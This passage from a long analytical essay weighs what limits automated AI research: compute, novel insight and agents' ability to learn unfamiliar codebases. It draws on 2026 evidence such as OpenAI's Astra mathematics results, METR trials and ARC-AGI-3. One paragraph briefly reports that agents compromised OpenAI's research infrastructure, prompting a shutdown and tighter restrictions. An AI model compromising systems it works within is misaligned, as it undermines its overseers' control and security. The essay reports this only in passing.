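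Researchers also have to divide the work without repeating it, learn from one another's results and combine them. Copies of an agent have some advantages here because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model also share its biases, and he thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

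How much this matters depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard models still hold. Slower improvement would delay an explosion. If the tools improved only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, to increasingly large groups of agents and seeing when additional agents mostly duplicate work.

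### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

OpenAI surveyed 101 members of its research organisation about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount.

A team that would give up 40% of its people to keep its agents expects the agents to make the remaining people about 1.67 times as productive. Suppose that ρ = 0 in the formula and that the team expects losing 30% of its compute to lower output as much as losing 40% of its people. Then 0.7^a = 0.6^(1 − a), which gives compute a weight of about 0.59. Either loss lowers output by about 19%, so the agents must raise output by about 23% to make up for it. In this calculation, people who are two-thirds more productive produce less than a quarter more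 research, because they have no more chips than before.

The answers count against the view that compute is the only thing that matters. If research needed labour and experiments in fixed proportions and experiments were already the scarce input, agents would add nothing, and nobody would give up chips to keep them. But the question was hypothetical, and the two medians may come from different people. A team that runs few experiments, such as one that builds infrastructure, could give up 30% of its compute without losing much.

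On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a software service that it used for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and the compute used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. For a time, software rather than the supply of chips limited this work.

On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to it on other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI reports that this rise made up for about 85% of the fall. By these figures, Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips allocated to reinforcement learning, and the total fell by only about 2%.

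Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if chips were scarce. But a company that has already paid for its chips has a reason to keep them running even on experiments of little value, and OpenAI did not report how useful the replacements were. The episode is better evidence that a rule restricting one model may do little to slow a company's research overall, because the company can move the chips to other work.

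### Automated but slow

A company could fully automate its research and still progress only a few times faster than before. Suppose its agents do all six phases without help and supply a hundred times the labour of its former staff. With ρ = −0.2, research goes six times as fast if compute's weight a is 0.5, and about three times as fast if it is 0.7. Scarce compute limits the speed, even though the agents can do all the work.

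Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automated research from self-sustaining acceleration. They call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, without human help and at equal cost. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in people, chips or other outside inputs. They warn that automation does not guarantee this acceleration, whereas I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

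*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI systems can take over the thinking that people do in research, and it explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Such a model can support a claim about which tasks agents will take over, but not a forecast of how quickly better AI systems will follow.

More chips do not give agents abilities they lack. The agents in the six-day shadow evaluation gave up good ideas after one weak test and left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have saved their papers.

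Compute still has some influence on whether agents replace people. Agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, and the daily use of OpenAI's heaviest users reached about $23,000 at customer prices in October. If chips become more expensive, people may do some of the work more cheaply than agents. Researchers with good taste would also become more valuable, because each poorly chosen experiment would waste more money.

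## Novel insight as the constraint

Some critics of the long-horizon argument expect automated research to run out of ideas worth testing, because they think language models lack novel insight. More chips would not help an optimiser team in that position. A novel insight is an idea that opens a line of work that recombining or tuning known methods would not have reached.

### What counts as a novel insight

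By this definition, an idea is a novel insight only if it leads to further work and people would have been unlikely to find it by just combining or adjusting existing methods. Many of the ideas behind modern AI are borderline cases.

The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, used familiar parts. Earlier translation systems already had its central mechanism, attention, which lets a network weigh each word of a text against the others. Those systems also read the text one word at a time, and the transformer's designers removed that step. An automatic search that deleted each component in turn could have tried the same thing. But a search that kept only immediate improvements would probably have rejected it, because a network that stops reading in sequence loses track of word order unless it has another way to represent it. The idea paid off only in combination with other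 changes, so it fits the definition of novel insight.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of input to a few specialised parts of the network instead of the whole network. Researchers proposed the method in 1991, and it led to further research. Adding it to transformers some thirty years later was not a novel insight, since both methods were already known, but it meant that models needed much less computation to run for their size. An idea's value to an AI company can therefore have little to do with its novelty.

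Suppose a member of the optimiser team mistypes the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and the loss falls by 5%. She has only found a lucky setting, which an automatic search would also have found. If she then works out why it helped and derives a rule that gives the right learning rate for a model of any size, that rule may well be an insight.

The hardest case is a proof that joins two known techniques, because it is by definition a recombination. A field with 1,000 techniques has 499,500 possible pairs, which a program could try in under a year at one minute each. There are about 10^15 chains of five techniques, and trying them all at that rate would take almost two billion years. Whether recombination "would have reached" a proof therefore depends on how much search someone can do and how well they choose where to look. As search takes less compute and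 gets better, fewer ideas will count as novel insights.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a case that is similarly hard to classify. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they published the result, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, DeepMind's research agent, which returned five ranked explanations within two days, including the team's own. Co-Scientist can't have copied the unpublished answer, but it may have combined clues from the team's earlier papers, and Penadés had already supplied the question.

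### Months of refinement

An agent could work coherently for months and still only refine what people already know. The Dublin agent that spent ten weeks on a vision transformer mostly varied its own design, and Li and colleagues found a new approach in only three of 252 solutions. With more time, these agents would have tried more variations, but the extra ones might not have produced anything new.

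A simple model of an AI company illustrates how novel insight could be the constraint. Senior researchers pick a few ideas from a pool, test them in large experiments and use the results to choose the next ones. Agents that prepare experiments faster help the company get through the pool sooner. If they can't also add better ideas, the quality of the pool still depends on people, and faster engineering only makes the good ideas run out sooner.

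In early 2025, contributors to LessWrong were still debating whether language models had produced even one novel insight. Sceptics thought it significant that models trained on far more text than any person could read had made no important discovery. That position became much harder to defend in the summer of 2026. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which had been open for a long time, concerns when a function made of polynomials can be reversed. Alpöge announced the result in a tweet instead of a paper, but a counterexample of this kind is easy to check by direct calculation.

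### Ten open problems

In August, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, which it released a month later as GPT-6 Astra. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reproduces the company's statement. One result establishes that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory, the algebra of symmetry. Another disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, a longstanding claim about when an algebraic object built from a group uniquely determines that group. Others improve the known limits on how densely identical balls can fill high-dimensional space, or settle three of Paul Erdős's problems.

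OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 at its prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help. Finally, the model translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

GPT-5.6 Sol had spent $3,000 on its one weak paper in the shadow evaluation, whereas Astra solved ten open problems for $2,000. Astra is a stronger model, and the $2,000 probably excludes spending on problems it failed to solve. Still, $200 per solution buys only a few hours of agent work at the rate OpenAI's researchers used agents in October, so these results evidently did not require agents that could stay coherent for weeks. Astra probably also benefited from a precise question and an exact test of the answer, which the agents in the shadow evaluation lacked.

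### Failures, replications and checks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, accepted that Astra was impressive but denied that its success in mathematics would carry over to other fields. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he calls this inference a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what holds for a part holds for the whole. He argues that mathematics is special because a program can verify a proof and developers can generate unlimited correct examples to train a model on, while neither is possible for a military strategy.

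AI research falls somewhere between the two. Code for training a model is easy to check, and Marcus himself groups coding with mathematics. A new design for the largest models is much harder to check. His argument therefore applies most strongly to the kind of idea that would make a large difference to AI progress.

Marcus also criticises OpenAI for reporting only successes. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, and added that it had not spent much on each. Ernest Davis, a frequent co-author of Marcus, suggested that the significance of the results could depend on the number of attempts, which OpenAI has not reported. Solving ten conjectures picked at random would be amazing, but solving ten out of fifty hand-picked ones would be less so. If OpenAI had tried all of the roughly 1,000 open Erdős problems and 10,000 others, the failures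 would reveal a good deal about Astra's limits.

In that last case, Astra would have solved fewer than one problem in a thousand. If each failure cost as much as a success, the total would have been $2.2 million in tokens, or $220,000 per solution. Davis also thinks the salaries of the people involved came to at least $20,000. Even so, a company might consider $220,000 a reasonable price for settling a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Even if Astra can't solve most problems, it could still be useful for finding the ones it can.

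Alpöge showed that the results depended less on Astra than OpenAI's announcement suggested. According to Marcus in *Two critical updates re*, Alpöge reproduced about half of them within 24 hours with Claude Fable, which Anthropic had already released. Marcus suspects that OpenAI's real advance was finding out which open problems suit this kind of search. Zvi thinks earlier models could have solved some of the problems if asked, and he quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable have both proved in ordinary chat windows that non-sofic groups exist.

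The replication is weaker evidence than it seems, because knowing that a solution exists helps a great deal. Someone who has heard that Connes's conjecture is false will not spend a week trying to prove it. Still, the choice of problem matters in both Marcus's explanation and Zvi's. People at OpenAI chose which problems to give Astra, so their research taste, as well as the model, may have contributed to the success.

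In a lecture on 26 July, before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao distinguished between solving open problems and building theory. Évariste Galois did both in the 1830s. He worked out which polynomial equations can be solved with a formula by using the idea of a group, which later mathematicians used to organise much of their field. Marcus, who reports Tao's distinction, sees no evidence that Astra can build theory and says the ten results contain no new techniques.

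Astra's results fit only part of the definition of novel insight so far. Mathematicians had failed to reach them, but it is too early to know whether they will open new lines of work. The non-sofic construction might become a tool that others use for decades, or it might answer one question and lead to no further work. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, whom Zvi quotes, rejected the idea that this was the most important day in the history of mathematics but considered the results concrete evidence of steep progress.

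The Lean proofs are good evidence that the arguments are valid. Zvi thought the signs were good, but he cautions that the proofs don't guarantee that each one establishes the claimed result. Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from the given definitions, so a person still has to confirm that those definitions mean what mathematicians mean by them. A slightly weaker definition could turn a famous conjecture into a much easier statement.

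In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. At one manuscript a week, a mathematician would need almost 14 years to read them all. Tao's term for this problem is "proof indigestion", which Marcus explains as AI producing a lot of mathematics that is largely true but not necessarily useful. A month later, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi mentioned a claimed Lean proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had not yet examined the proof. The hypothesis is short to state in Lean, so the usual worry about definitions should be fairly easy to resolve.

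### Who has the ideas in AI research

There is much less evidence of models producing new ideas in AI research. OpenAI's researchers partly credited Codex with some of the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but those ideas may have been novel insights or clever uses of known methods. Codex suggested a change to one researcher's idea, but that change could have been a minor adjustment or the part that mattered.

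Models can speed up research considerably without supplying its ideas. Infobae (2026) reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it judged to have reached the "High" level of its scale for AI self-improvement. The poll compares the model with an engineer, so it doesn't show whether the model could replace the person who thinks of the experiment.

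*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how a Chinese team from the Zhongguancun Academy and a partner institute built a fairly small language model of the same name, with agents helping at every stage. Nine core contributors each rated the agents' autonomy on 11 kinds of task, on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 2, AI carries out workflows that people specify. At level 4, it independently plans and carries out work towards an objective that people set, and at level 5 it also finds the objectives.

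The team agreed on level 4 for deployment and for running and monitoring experiments. It gave its lowest rating, level 2, to designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithms, and no contributor rated either above 3. It rated the other seven of the 11 tasks at level 3. Only one of the 99 individual ratings was a 5.

The ratings are nine colleagues' opinions of their own project, and they measure how much the agents did alone, not how good the agents' ideas were. The team may also have kept control of the architecture because a mistake there could ruin the whole training run. The low ratings for design fit the view that agents lack insight, but they could also reflect the agents' lack of taste or the team's caution.

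Academic scientists divide the work with AI in a similar way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists often asked it what to investigate when they were exploring directions, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji work for OpenAI, and their study shows how scientists choose to use ChatGPT, not whether scientists or ChatGPT come up with better questions.

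### Searching too narrowly

Agents may produce few new ideas because they explore too few directions. *AIM* (2026) compares agents that search among ideas, choosing a direction before they write code, with agents that keep modifying a solution. The agents that searched among ideas explored a much wider range of approaches on tasks such as making attention run faster, where many approaches exist but few give large gains.

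However, if an agent searches so widely that every experiment tests a new idea, no idea gets the tuning it may need to show its value. The agents in the shadow evaluation abandoned promising approaches after one weak test, so having more approaches to try would not have helped them much. An agent needs enough breadth to find an unusual idea and enough persistence to develop it, and long-horizon autonomy mostly helps with persistence.

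Training can also widen the range of ideas a model proposes. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to propose more original research. They sorted its proposals into seven broad kinds of research and measured how evenly the proposals covered those kinds. On a scale where 1 is full coverage, the score rose from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to about 1.4 more kinds. Leaving out a step that pushed the model towards less familiar actions removed about half of the gain. The narrow range of models' ideas therefore looks at least partly like a result of how developers train them rather than a fixed limit.

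More varied proposals may still be poor. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study that carried out ideas from models and from people. Ideas that had seemed highly novel as proposals did not hold up. The survey also warns that a thousand ideas may each look new compared with published work but follow only a handful of templates, which a judge who scores proposals one at a time can't detect. This could become a serious problem if a company ran a thousand copies of one model, because their ideas might amount to little more than those of ten copies.

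Designers of systems with many agents already try to keep the agents from converging on similar ideas. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes the Station, a shared environment that prompts agents to consider whether they are merely following trends and which technical assumptions everyone accepts without question. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), an organising agent is told to keep a diverse population of ideas and may not tell the other agents which ideas to work on. These instructions show that designers expect convergence, but they are not evidence that telling agents to diverge is enough to prevent it.

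### AI progress without new insights

If AI progress rarely needs novel insights, a lack of them may not hold automated research back for years. Clark's view that research is mostly perspiration implies as much, and *ZGCM-1* offers a concrete example of how far known methods can go. The team estimates that it reduced the time needed to train its model to a given loss by a factor of about 4.2, compared with a standard recipe. It multiplied four separate gains:

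1.4 × 1.5 × 1.8 × 1.1 ≈ 4.2

The factor of 1.4 came from restricting most layers of the network to the previous 128 tokens, a pattern Google had already used in its Gemma 3 models. Storing numbers less precisely during training gave 1.5, and the team kept this stable with a technique from a 2025 paper. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, gave 1.8. The last factor, from the placement of a standard component, rests on exploratory evidence. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the gains don't overlap, so 4.2 is a rough figure.

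Agents that could reliably find, test and combine existing methods such as the Muon optimiser would be very valuable even if they never had a novel insight. But other researchers had to invent those methods first. Muon is a smaller idea than the transformer, but inventing it took more than tuning an older optimiser's settings. Many ideas fall between routine adjustments and field-changing insights, and AI progress may depend more on a steady supply of them than on occasional breakthroughs.

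The rate of new insights would limit progress once agents could finish all the refinements each insight makes possible. Suppose a major insight arrives every four years and gives researchers four years of refinements to work through. Agents that refine ten times as fast would finish in about five months, then wait more than three and a half years for the next insight. Progress would come in bursts but would be no faster over a decade or two. If each insight instead provided ten years of refinements, human researchers would leave most of them undone when the next insight arrived. Agents could finish them all, making long-run progress up to 2.5 times as fast before insight became the limit.

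Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. *ZGCM-1* still uses a transformer nine years after the architecture was introduced, which suggests that one insight can last a long time. The mathematical results of August suggest that a field can have many unsolved problems that existing methods could solve, as the ten-year case assumes. But the largest AI companies have probably already adopted most of the published methods that gave the Zhongguancun team its fourfold gain, so they may have much less left to gain.

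The calculation also assumes that insights arrive at a fixed rate. Faster refinement could bring them sooner, because researchers often get new ideas from unexpected results. If agents ran ten times as many experiments, a person might come across ten times as many oddities like the mistyped learning rate. Someone would still need the research taste to notice that one of them was worth explaining.

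## Learning an unfamiliar codebase as the constraint

An idea can improve a model only after someone builds it into the AI company's software, which is large, private and full of unwritten conventions. Some critics think agents struggle with this software because of poor sample efficiency, meaning that they need too much experience to become competent at something unfamiliar.

### What there is to learn and where an agent keeps it

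Suppose the optimiser team's software saves a half-trained model as one file per chip, and the restart program must load the files in a particular order that nobody has documented. A new engineer gets the order wrong, sees one run crash, asks a colleague and remembers the rule for years. An agent that needed twenty crashes to work out the rule would be much less sample-efficient, even if it read code a hundred times as fast.

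Fast reading can make up for poor sample efficiency when the answer is in the files, but it helps much less when the only way to learn a rule is to crash a training run on a thousand chips.

The simplest way for an agent to learn a codebase is to read files into its context window. If a line of code averages ten tokens, a million-line codebase takes up ten million tokens, ten times the size of a million-token context window. The agent therefore has to choose what to read, and it loses what it has read when the session ends.

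Notes can carry some of this knowledge into the next session. The chip maker NVIDIA describes two kinds in a 2026 guide to running research agents on its software. An instruction file gives the local rules a coding agent may not know, such as where to store saved models and which measurements count. The agent also keeps a log of its goals, decisions and important files, which it loads after a lost connection. The guide promotes NVIDIA's products, so it is better evidence of what people find agents lack than of how well the files work.

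Finally, a developer can train the model further on the company's code and records. This changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so every copy of the updated model has the knowledge in every session. But training usually takes many more examples than the one or two a person needs, and the knowledge can become outdated as engineers keep changing the code.

### Twenty-six hours or eighty

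Suppose a person spends 6 hours learning a codebase and then 2 hours on each of ten tasks, for a total of 26 hours. An agent that works at the same speed but has to relearn the codebase for each task needs 8 hours per task, or 80 in all, which is about three times as long. In general, if learning takes L hours and each of N tasks takes W hours, the person needs L + NW hours and the agent needs N(L + W). With 6 hours of learning and 2 hours per task, the ratio approaches four as the number of tasks grows.

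The table shows how notes and faster reading change the total. The agent with notes spends half an hour reading them before every task except the first.

| Worker | First task | Each later task | Ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who remembers | 8 hours | 2 hours | 26 hours |
| Agent that relearns everything | 8 hours | 8 hours | 80 hours |
| Agent with complete notes | 8 hours | 2.5 hours | 30.5 hours |
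| Agent whose notes leave an hour's worth to relearn | 8 hours | 3.5 hours | 39.5 hours |
| Agent without notes that learns ten times as fast | 2.6 hours | 2.6 hours | 26 hours |
| Agent without notes that learns only half of the material ten times as fast | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 53 hours |

An agent that learns ten times as fast as the person but remembers nothing between tasks takes as long as she does over ten tasks. Over a hundred tasks it needs 260 hours and she needs 206, a modest penalty. Forgetting therefore matters little if learning a codebase consists only of reading. The last row is less favourable to the agent because half of the learning is work that faster reading can't shorten, such as waiting for a test run to fail or for a colleague to explain a decision.

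The example doesn't account for mistakes. The agent has ten chances to misunderstand the codebase, while the person has only one and can correct her misunderstanding permanently.

### Newcomers' hours and maintainers' hours

The first task in the example takes a newcomer 8 hours and the maintainer, who already knows the code, only 2 hours. METR would rate it at about 8 hours, because the people it times are new to the code. METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, since professionals know far more about their own projects. METR (2026) also says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed.

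An agent can save much more time for someone new to a codebase than for its maintainer. Suppose a task takes a freelancer new to the code 8 hours and the maintainer 2. An agent has a 50% chance of completing it, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the task alone. On average, the freelancer then spends 0.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5 hours and saves 3.5, while the maintainer spends 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 hours and saves half an hour. If briefing and checking take an hour, the maintainer saves nothing, and if they take longer, the agent slows him down.

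Samuel Albanie, a machine learning researcher who commented on METR's original paper, pointed to a small test in it where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on five issues from METR's own software. Dividing Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon by those factors gives between 53 minutes and a little over 3 hours of a maintainer's time. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded half the time on tasks of about 2 hours 13 minutes, which falls in that range. This fits the idea that METR's slower outsiders account for part of the gap between the two models' figures, but five issues and two different models can't establish a conversion rate.

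Albanie attributed the maintainers' advantage mostly to the time they had already spent learning the project, although METR's staff are also a highly selected group. Models can read far faster than people, but in 2025 agents did not have access to the chat threads, emails, plans and records of old problems that a new employee sees. He called this unused information a "context overhang" and predicted that horizons would rise sharply once agents had access to it. He expected economic pressure to overcome the obstacles to giving agents this access, which include information security and records that only people can easily use.

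His argument is strong for knowledge that is recorded somewhere, but weaker for the file order in the optimiser team's software, which isn't in any chat thread because the two people who know it sit next to each other.

### METR's developer trial

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test how much agents help people who know their code well. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them faster.

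The maintainer in the example would be 19% slower if briefing and checking the agent took him about an hour and 23 minutes per task. The slowdown could also have other explanations, such as poor tools in early 2025. The trial had no newcomers to compare with the experienced developers, so it couldn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

In a related study, METR (2025) gave real issues from open-source projects to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early that year. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR also checked whether the maintainers could have accepted the work as is, which requires adequate tests, documentation that meets the project's standards and code that others can maintain. It concluded that automatic scoring overestimated the agent's ability. Many of the maintainers' extra requirements are conventions that a newcomer would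 also have to learn.

The trial's result is now mostly of historical interest. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he could finish in two hours with AI but that would take him twenty without it. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. A reanalysis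 of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These estimates still exclude the tasks that developers never submitted.

The second experiment offers little support for the view that unfamiliar code is the main constraint on agents. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature, so agents had less to learn and should have helped more, but the estimated gain was smaller for these developers than for the returning ones. The intervals overlap too much for this result to refute the view, and the returning developers may have gained more because they had become better at using AI.

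### The case that agents must learn on the job

The best-known case that agents' inability to learn on the job is the main obstacle comes from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviews AI researchers. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he called the lack of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement through practice, "a huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten, even though the tasks were short and involved only text. His human editors had become very good because they noticed small things themselves and adjusted.

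Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. After each student makes a mistake and leaves, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play from scratch. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Models do improve within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's paragraphs, its later suggestions got better, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended.

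He thinks summaries are a poor remedy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid improvements that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the session summary left out the reasons for them.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. In December 2025, he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that companies would probably release an early form of continual learning in 2026, but that a human-level version might take another five to ten years. In a forum copy of the essay, titled *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he also argues that companies are wasting their effort by training models in advance to use particular software if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

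The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which models keep nothing between sessions but learn each new job so quickly that this hardly matters. The agent that ties with the person at 26 hours is an example. Another reply is that people can reorganise work around systems that keep nothing between sessions, for example by keeping better records, and still gain a great deal.

Patel's account also suggests that AI research is a favourable case. He expects summaries to be unreliable mainly outside software engineering, which he describes as very text-based. An agent can look up a programming convention far more easily than an editor's sense of what will interest an audience. Judging which experiments to run is probably closer to editing, so the argument may matter more for research taste than for codebases. His evidence is one person's experience with models from 2025, but the weakness he describes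 has not disappeared. In 2026, Li and colleagues found that lessons from one task helped with another only inconsistently.

### Games without instructions

Private codebases are hard for outsiders to study, so the clearest public test of learning in an unfamiliar setting uses games. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based puzzles with no instructions, so players have to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so it measures learning from experience more directly than most benchmarks.

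In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness caused much of the difficulty. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead of dropping it, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens. The average human tester scored an estimated 48%.

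OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize saw a similar effect when it tested a stronger model itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% on a separate set of games with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored up to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories.

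Across reasoning settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. More reasoning seems to have partly compensated for lost memory, and was hardly needed when the memory was intact. On games that the model solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast and used about half as many tokens.

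Astra's notes were unusually good. It invented a compact shorthand for the objects, rules and remaining steps in each game, and ARC Prize singled out the shorthand's precision. But with the notes alone, Astra scored far below its best. This supports Patel's point that written notes lose something important, although the better harness also relied on summaries when a game became long.

With its memory preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after models could solve the games. So poor sample efficiency is no longer a general weakness of the best models, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

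A company's codebase differs from those games, where every action gets an immediate response and the rules never change. An engineer who saves files in the wrong order may not find out until two days later, when a run crashes for an unrelated reason and fails to restart. ARC Prize notes that its games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The benchmark also measures learning only within one game, so it doesn't test whether a model would remember a game a week later.

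### Troubleshooting inside OpenAI

OpenAI's own software is a more realistic test. Staff have told the company that agents "excel at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure", which OpenAI calls anecdotal evidence. The drop in researchers' requests for human help also suggests that agents are good at this. The team that ended its office hours now uses the time to improve its systems.

These questions are about private software that no outsider has seen. If agents needed months to learn a codebase, they could hardly have replaced the colleagues who used to answer them. Troubleshooting also suits an agent without lasting memory, because it can read the error message and the relevant files, try a repair and see within minutes whether the program runs.

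Agents did much worse at other work on the same company's software, succeeding on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code. One explanation is that a repair involves a few conventions, while new inference code has to follow many at once. An agent that followed each convention correctly 97% of the time would finish a job with 11 conventions 72% of the time and a job with 45 conventions 25% of the time. I chose 11 and 45 to match OpenAI's success rates for technical questions and inference code, so the calculation shows only that a small weakness could produce a large gap. Inference code may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the codebase, such as strict limits on speed and memory.

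OpenAI's figures don't show how its agents get their knowledge of the codebase. The agents may read the relevant files each time, use notes that engineers wrote for them, or run on models that OpenAI has trained on its own code. A company that relied on such training would have an advantage that outsiders using the same harness could not reproduce.

### A rival or a component

Within a single long project, learning the codebase is part of long-horizon autonomy. A newcomer's 8-hour task includes 6 hours of learning, and an agent can't finish it without learning the codebase and remembering what it learned until the end. New employees often take about a month to become productive, so an agent that could work coherently for a month should be able to learn a company's software as they do. Better memory alone removed nearly all of Astra's failures in unfamiliar games, which supports this view.

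An agent could have a one-month horizon and still start every project knowing as little about the codebase as a new hire. It would meet the definition of long-horizon autonomy each time, since it finishes the work without help, but it would need 80 hours where a person needs 26. Longer horizons would not fix this, but better notes, faster learning or further training would, and companies can pursue all three without making agents more coherent.

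Poor retention between projects therefore does more to raise the cost of automated research than to prevent it. The size of the increase depends on the share of a codebase that an agent can learn by reading. A company could measure that share by giving an agent ten tasks in one private codebase and ten similar tasks in ten different ones. If the agent worked no faster on the tenth task in the single codebase than on the first, its notes would be of little use. If it worked as fast in the ten unfamiliar codebases as in the familiar one, notes could add little to what it learned by reading.

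## Forecasting models that put the constraints in order

Several forecasters and economists see AI research as limited by one constraint after another, and try to estimate when each will stop binding. For example, poor research taste or a shortage of chips can still hold an AI company back after its agents have learned its software.

### What eight researchers expected in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI which parts of their work AI would take over first. They thought writing code, fixing errors and monitoring training runs would be the easiest to automate. They expected choosing a research direction and interpreting results to be the hardest, because both need deep reasoning in new situations. Choosing a direction takes little of a researcher's time but largely decides whether a project is productive. They placed organising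 a training run across many chips in between, partly because many of the details are missing from models' training data.

All eight participants expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation. Two thought that by 2029 agents would run experiments from a plain description, which could cover half or more of their own work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

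The two optimists were closer to the truth. By 2026, Claude was running hundreds of experiments from a single research question in the shadow evaluation. The predicted order has held up less well. OpenAI's agents do best at monitoring training runs, as the eight expected, but they succeed without help more often at analysis than at building research infrastructure. "Analysis" may refer to different work in the two cases, since much of it at OpenAI could be computing and plotting results, while Owen's participants meant judging whether results support a hypothesis.

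The participants named five obstacles to automation: reliability, long-context reasoning, open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty. The first two are close to coherence, and the other three are closer to taste and insight. So people doing the work already saw coherence as one problem among several in 2024.

### From an automated coder to superintelligence

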